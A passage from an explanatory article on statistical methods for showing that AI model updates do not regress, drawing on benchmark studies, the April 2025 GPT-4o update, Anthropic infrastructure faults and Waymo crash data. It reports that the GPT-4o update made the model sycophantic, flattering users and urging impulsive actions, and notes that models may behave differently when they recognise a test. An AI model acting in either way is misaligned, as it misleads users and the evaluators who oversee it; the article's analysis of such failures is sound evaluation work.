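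No search can find a slice that depends on something the developer didn't record. If the assistant does badly when people ask on behalf of a sick child, and no recorded attribute identifies those requests, the failures will look unrelated.

### How much of real use the list leaves out

A developer can estimate how much use falls outside a list of known types without grading a single answer. The method, Good-Turing estimation, goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a random sample of $n$ conversations contains $N_1$ types that occur exactly once, the estimated share of use that belongs to unseen types is

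$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

This is because a conversation's type is absent from the rest of the sample only if that type occurs once. If 300 types occur once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, then 300 of those conversations are of a type not found among the others, so the next conversation has about a 3% chance of being of a new type.

This matters most if the developer lists the types in the sample and writes test prompts for each. The tests then leave out 3% of use, so the assistant could fail on up to 30 requests in 1,000 overall even if it never fails on a listed type. Random draws from real use avoid this problem because they include new types as often as real use does. If the 10,000 conversations are the trials and the assistant fails in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Under that bound, if unseen types make up 3% of use, the assistant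 can fail on at most about 1% of the requests in those types combined, although it could fail every time on any one type.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides up use. If "medicine questions in Swahili" is a single type, the sample may contain dozens of examples, but if each medicine is a separate type, many will appear only once. If every conversation is its own type, the estimated unseen share is 100%. The types need to be broad enough to recur but narrow enough that requests of the same type fail at similar rates.

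### Test prompts that differ from real requests

Passing a test on one kind of request proves nothing about how a model handles another kind unless some assumption links them. Kaur proves this with a model that fails on every request in a certain set and on no others. If test prompts almost never come from that set but real requests almost always do, the model can pass the test and still fail nearly every time in use.

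Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out one such link for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They divide requests into kinds and assume that each kind fails equally often in the test and in use, so only the mix may differ. Let kind $i$ have $n_i$ clean trials, a share $p_i$ of real use and an unknown failure rate $q_i$. The chance of a completely clean test is at most $e^{-\sum n_i q_i}$. If the failure rates leave that chance at 5% or more, then $\sum n_i q_i$ can be at most about 3. The overall failure rate $\sum p_i q_i$ is highest when all the failures are in the kind that has the fewest trials relative to its use, which gives

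$$\text{overall failure rate} \le 3\,\max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

If the test has the same mix of task types as real use, this bound is the rule of three. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a task type's share of real use to its share of the test.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 failure-free trials of five kinds support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Only six of those trials (0.2%) are of one particular kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real use, the exact bound rises to 40 in 1,000. With 300 extra trials of that kind, the bound stays at or below 2.2 in 1,000 for any shift in use of up to ten percentage points, and with 300 extra trials of every kind, the original bound still holds.

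The same method works inside a slice. If medicine questions in Swahili come in 50 kinds and none makes up more than a tenth of the slice, 300 clean trials of each kind support a bound of 1 in 1,000, whatever the mix of kinds. This takes 15,000 trials in total instead of 2,995. A kind with no trials adds its entire share of use to the bound.

When the mix of test prompts differs from real use, a comparison between two versions is less reliable than a cap on the failure rate. Suppose 90% of the test prompts use textbook language and 10% use everyday speech. The candidate has 0.2 fewer failures per 1,000 than the current version on the first kind and 1 more per 1,000 on the second, so it does better in the test by 0.08 per 1,000. If real requests are half of each kind, it does worse by 0.4 per 1,000. The change in mix reverses the comparison, but it can raise either version's overall failure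 rate at most fivefold, because the share of everyday speech rises from 10% to 50%.

Kaur measured how far two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity counted shared words, and another used a language model to compare meanings. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, with scores of 0.18 to 0.19 against about 0.06. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from real use.

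These results show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, which is unsurprising for lists of harmful requests. As Kaur points out, the results don't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and the resemblance may be close. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks. Similarity scores also can't show whether a model fails more or less often on the benchmarks than in use. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so matching the prompts to real requests is not always enough.

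### What records of real use leave out

Testing the candidate on logged requests avoids most of this mismatch, but only for the first message of each conversation. Later messages respond to the incumbent's replies, and people would have written something else if the candidate had answered. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty for a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the record doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

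Records may also leave out what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who know whether a monitor's mistake was a missed danger or a false alarm with assessors who know only that it made a mistake. Using conservative Bayesian inference, both kinds of assessor need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence if the monitor makes no mistakes. In one calculation, the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of mistake then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, while one who doesn't needs roughly a thousandth as many.

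The assessor with less information is therefore more confident. This is because a good monitor might make almost all its mistakes in one direction. If the first mistake is a false alarm, and good monitors might practically never raise them, then this monitor is probably not a good one. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never make that kind of mistake, no amount of further evidence is enough. An assessor without the label doesn't know which kind of mistake it was, so they can't draw this conclusion and treat the mistake as ordinary bad luck.

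Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of missing labels and using the lowest result. Their reliability targets are illustrative, and the model covers only missing labels, not wrong labels or unnoticed failures.

### Trials that fail together

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. If $m$ prompts in a family each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

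$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so Kaur takes the effective sample size to be about 29% of the number of trials.

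Kaur calls the effective sample size a rough guide when a test finds no failures and recommends a beta-binomial model instead, with families in place of slices. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 requests and the test has 3,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the system has a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If they come in 120 families of 25, with the same correlation of 0.1, that chance is 23% by the beta-binomial model and 41% by the effective sample size. Lowering it to 5% takes about 6,100 prompts by the beta-binomial model. The developer also can't measure the correlation from a test with no failures, because it doesn't show whether failures cluster. The safest choice is to count each family as one trial, which leaves 120 trials.

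Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts about half the answers had this problem. The failure rate per answer would better reflect what users receive, but the model card doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

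*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much such answers vary. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. At a temperature of 1, changing only the seed changed the label for 13% to 24% of the prompts.

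Some of this variation comes from the judge. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always give the same answer, 5% to 12% of labels changed, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous requests, especially those for copyrighted text.

Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is right if the aim is to classify each prompt. But one answer to each of 3,000 different prompts gives a better estimate of a slice's failure rate than ten answers to each of 300, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. The temperature also has to match real use, because a system tested at zero behaves differently when released at 1.

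### When a spotless record lowers confidence

If the developer isn't certain that the trials are independent, a long record without failures can be worse than one with a few. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with a failure rate $x$ and a probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of $n$ clean trials is

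$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, the trials are independent and the chance of a clean record is $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, the system either fails every trial or passes every trial, so the chance is $1-x$ however long the test is. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests would then pass a test of any length 99.99% of the time, as Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. This could happen if all the test inputs are easy or if the grader misses failures.

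In a simplified version of one of their examples, the developer is 75% confident that the system fails once in 100,000 requests, and otherwise expects a failure rate just above the bound of 1 in 10,000. In the last column, there is a 1% probability that the system is bad and its trials are perfectly correlated.

| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
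|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Even the good system should fail about five times in 500,000 trials. If it never fails, the most likely explanation is that the test can't detect failures. A single failure rules out perfect correlation, because a perfectly correlated system would have failed in every trial or in none. Confidence is then above 99%, even with the least favourable correlation that still fits the results.

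In Salako and Zhao's full model, failures reduce confidence more than this, as they do in other conservative Bayesian calculations. Confidence can still approach certainty after a failure, but each further failure greatly increases the number of clean trials needed, especially when failures are consecutive. If the developer is 75% sure that the system has no faults at all, which is plausible only for very simple systems, confidence after a clean record levels off at about 98.7% instead of collapsing.

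A developer who doubts a clean test record can run the same test on a version that is known to fail. If that version also passes, the test has missed known failures and the clean record can't be trusted. If that version fails, the test can detect at least the kinds of failure it has.

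## What is known from updates to real systems

Published studies of model updates mostly measure common errors, because those take the fewest trials to measure. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) compared how accurately five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, labeled online texts as toxic or harmless. The study used four prompts and two collections of texts, and treated every pair of models as a possible update, giving 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than 5%. Counting only consecutive releases, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons.

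After one of these updates, accuracy averaged over the four prompts rose by about 12 percentage points on the collection of general web comments but fell by about 17 on the collection of discussions among programmers. A developer who tested only the web comments would have seen a large improvement.

Ma and colleagues also found that 10.9% of all predictions went from right to wrong. In the collection of programmers' discussions, 90% of these losses were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the total. A toxic discussion was therefore about 12 times as likely as a harmless one to lose its correct label, which for a moderation service means missing abuse it previously caught.

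In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) measured what share of a new version's errors the old version didn't make. They studied software that turns spoken-style requests into commands. Moving to a larger model raised accuracy on the parts of each request by 0.77 points, but 29% of the larger model's errors were on parts the smaller one had got right.

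### No reliable warning sign

The newest of these studies (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) covers five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the five updates.

| Benchmark | Right answers that turned wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25% to 29% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29% to 47% | +1.1 to +7.6 |
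| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 3% to 24% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5% to 55% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 10% to 25% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 10% to 14% | +2.2 to +15.0 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cases. For instance, Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, but correctly answered about 430 that Qwen2.5 had gotten wrong.

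Lucky guesses inflate the losses measured on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, the old versions got 28% to 33% of the questions right, and random guessing would get 25%, so many of their right answers were probably luck. A new guess at the same question would be wrong three times out of four. Luck explains much less of the losses in mathematics and code, where a guess is rarely right.

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that could flag these losses in advance. With one, a developer might test only the inputs at risk, or send them to the old version. They tried the models' confidence and several measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differ. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple choice and simpler mathematics. Differences between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best for every task and update.

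The signals were also weaker in realistic conditions. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence was lower on a question it got wrong than on one it got right 82% to 85% of the time. In real use nobody knows which answers the old model got right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model in three test cases. Only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three more problems solved out of 164.

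None of these studies measured failures as rare as 1 in 10,000, but they make it hard to argue that retraining leaves most behavior unchanged. A developer needs that argument to rely on the previous version's record.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had responded well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response.

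A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident, wrongly, that the update was good. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people may well give higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for this update, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

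OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. If so, testing each change separately would have missed it. This also weakens the case for trusting an update just because each of its small changes seems harmless.

The company has since added tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a release if proxy measurements or testers' impressions indicate problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. The new policy is closer to the rule of keeping the current model until the evidence is good enough, though a tester's impression has no known error rate.

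### Regressions without a new model

The software and hardware that run a model can also cause a regression. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another corrupted the output, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). The third, a compiler fault, sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

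The slices here were routes through Anthropic's systems, which would not appear in a list of languages and tasks. The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. If misrouted requests failed ten percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.08 points. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then made the fault more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

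McAllister reports that about 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester using Google's service would have needed at least 750,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so a tester who sent many messages in one conversation would have learned little more than from the first message.

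Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes," the company explains in a passage quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts such a recovery as a success. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Such limits are an obstacle to any plan to certify an update by grading real traffic. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

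InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software for exact results. Statistical tests are an inefficient way to find faults like these. When the same model runs on two kinds of hardware, its probabilities for the next word should be nearly identical, so a developer can compare them directly without waiting for failures. Even that comparison might have missed the compiler fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on.

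A second group of incidents followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes made in March and April:

- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, and it accepted the trade-off. Users did not, and it reversed the change.
- A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, instead cleared it at every later turn. The fault got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, because it affected only sessions that had been idle.
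- A new instruction told the models to keep their text short. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions, but a broader set of evaluations, run after the release, included one with a drop of 3% for two models.

In the last case, Anthropic released the instruction because its tests had found no harm, a rule that is easiest to pass when there is little data. If two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, a test that rules out a drop of three percentage points needs about 690 tasks to pass an equally good candidate 80% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks it used. When many evaluations are run, at least one is likely to show a drop by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation if both models show the drop.

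The time from each change to its first fix or reversal varied widely:

| Change | Who met the problem | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | All users of the model | 3 |
| Misrouted requests, August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first | 30 |
| Corrupted output, August 2025 | Some requests to three models | 8 |
| Compiler fault, August 2025 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | 10 |
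| Less reasoning by default, March 2026 | Users who kept the default | 34 |
| Lost reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour | 15 |
| Length limits, April 2026 | Claude Code users | 4 |

Two of the slowest fixes were for faults that affected a small part of use. The slowest was for a trade-off that Anthropic had knowingly chosen. The quick reversal of the length limits was also partly luck, because engineers were already investigating the other complaints.

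Seven incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a fair sample, because the companies investigated only after users noticed the problems and complained. The three changes in 2026 each affected "a different slice of traffic" at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. If an update made Swahili answers about medicines five times as likely to be wrong, a company might never receive enough complaints to investigate.

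### Waymo's slices

Self-driving cars provide better data, because operators in the United States must report their crashes. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and publishes the results by city and type of crash. Through June 2026, its cars had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 271 million miles, 95% fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

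The average does not show that much more is known about some cities than others. The counts below were calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the last column gives the exact bound calculated from each count.

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
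| San Francisco | 82 | 32.6 | 2 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67 | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 9 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

Waymo lists Los Angeles, Atlanta and Austin as having 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The evidence for a large reduction is strong in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes. Austin is borderline, because the two-sided 95% interval that Waymo uses would just include the human rate.

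For more common crashes, even Atlanta has enough data. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes with any injury there, against about 56 expected for human drivers. But an overall reduction in injuries doesn't show that every type of crash has become less frequent. Across the whole fleet, Waymo's cars had 12 intersection crashes in which an airbag opened, against 241 expected. They also had 9 head-on airbag crashes against 13 expected, and 19 secondary ones against 30. Waymo marks neither of these last two differences as statistically significant. If the true head-on rate is 9/13 of the human one, then by the RAND formula it would take about 940 million miles to show an improvement, three and a half times what the fleet has driven. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to test for a difference.

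An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but it did worse than them in one city. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had a higher rate of police-reportable crashes in Austin, one of the four cities in the study. The study used about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different kind of crash and run to June 2026. Waymo had driven only 10.7 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025, a year after the study's data end, so the Austin result rests on a small part of the study's 50 million miles.

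### Comparing Waymo with its earlier self

All these figures compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo doesn't publish a comparison of each software release with the one before. It combines the miles driven by all releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power. It uses a separate safety process to judge new releases before deploying them.

Subtracting Waymo's totals through December 2025 from those through June 2026 gives a rough substitute. The table shows crashes per million miles.

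| City | Any injury, to end of 2025 | Any injury, first half of 2026 | Airbag opened, to end of 2025 | Airbag opened, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Injury crash rates fell in all four cities, but the rate of crashes in which an airbag opened rose in two of them. The largest rise was in Los Angeles, from 8 crashes in 37.9 million miles to 11 in 29.2 million. The rate increased by 78%, but the 90% interval runs from a fall of 25% to more than a fourfold rise. Because this was the worst of eight comparisons, it is also more likely to be a chance result. Waymo may have driven in different areas or conditions in 2026, or revised its earlier counts, so even a real change might not be due to the software.

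The data therefore neither show a regression in Los Angeles nor rule out a large one. Ruling out a doubling of the crash rate takes about 26 crashes from each version. At 0.21 crashes per million miles, each version would need to drive 124 million miles in Los Angeles, or about two years of driving there at the pace of early 2026. Ruling out a doubling of the rate of serious-injury crashes, of which there were three in 271 million miles, would take about 2.4 billion miles per version across the whole fleet.

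### What public test results can support

Safety benchmarks for language models are much smaller than Waymo's record. Kaur examined eight widely used suites and calculated each one's chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%. The chance ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520), the two most cited sets of harmful prompts.

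These figures describe each suite's size at an assumed failure rate, not its quality. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. The XSTest prompts in Kaur's count are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. At a failure rate of 8 in 100, half of the suites have adequate power.

A developer who used AdvBench's 520 prompts to rule out a doubling of the failure rate would have similar trouble. If both versions fail on 1 prompt in 100 and their failures are unrelated, each fails about five times, and an equally good candidate passes the test only about one time in five. If the prompts were spread over ten kinds of harm, each version would average about half a failure per kind.

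Kaur also reviewed nine public safety disclosures from developers of leading models, including the older Claude 2 model card. Only one result across all nine came with both the exact number of harmful answers and the exact number of trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. Without the counts, a reader can't tell how precise a percentage is. A failure rate of 1% has a 95% upper bound of 4.7% if it comes from 100 trials and 1.2% if from 10,000.

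Kaur proposes a reporting template that developers would fill in for each model and each category of harm. They would report the number of trials and failures, the number of answers sampled per prompt, the correlation between related prompts, an upper bound on the failure rate and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Kaur argues that this would mostly mean reporting data that laboratories already have.

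The template describes one model at a time. To support a no-regression claim, a developer would also need to report how often the two versions failed on the same prompts. Suppose each version fails on 5 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. If both fail on the same five, the developer can rule out a worsening of more than about 0.6 percentage points on prompts of that kind. If the two sets of five don't overlap, the limit is about 1 point, even though each version's published failure rate would be the same in both cases.
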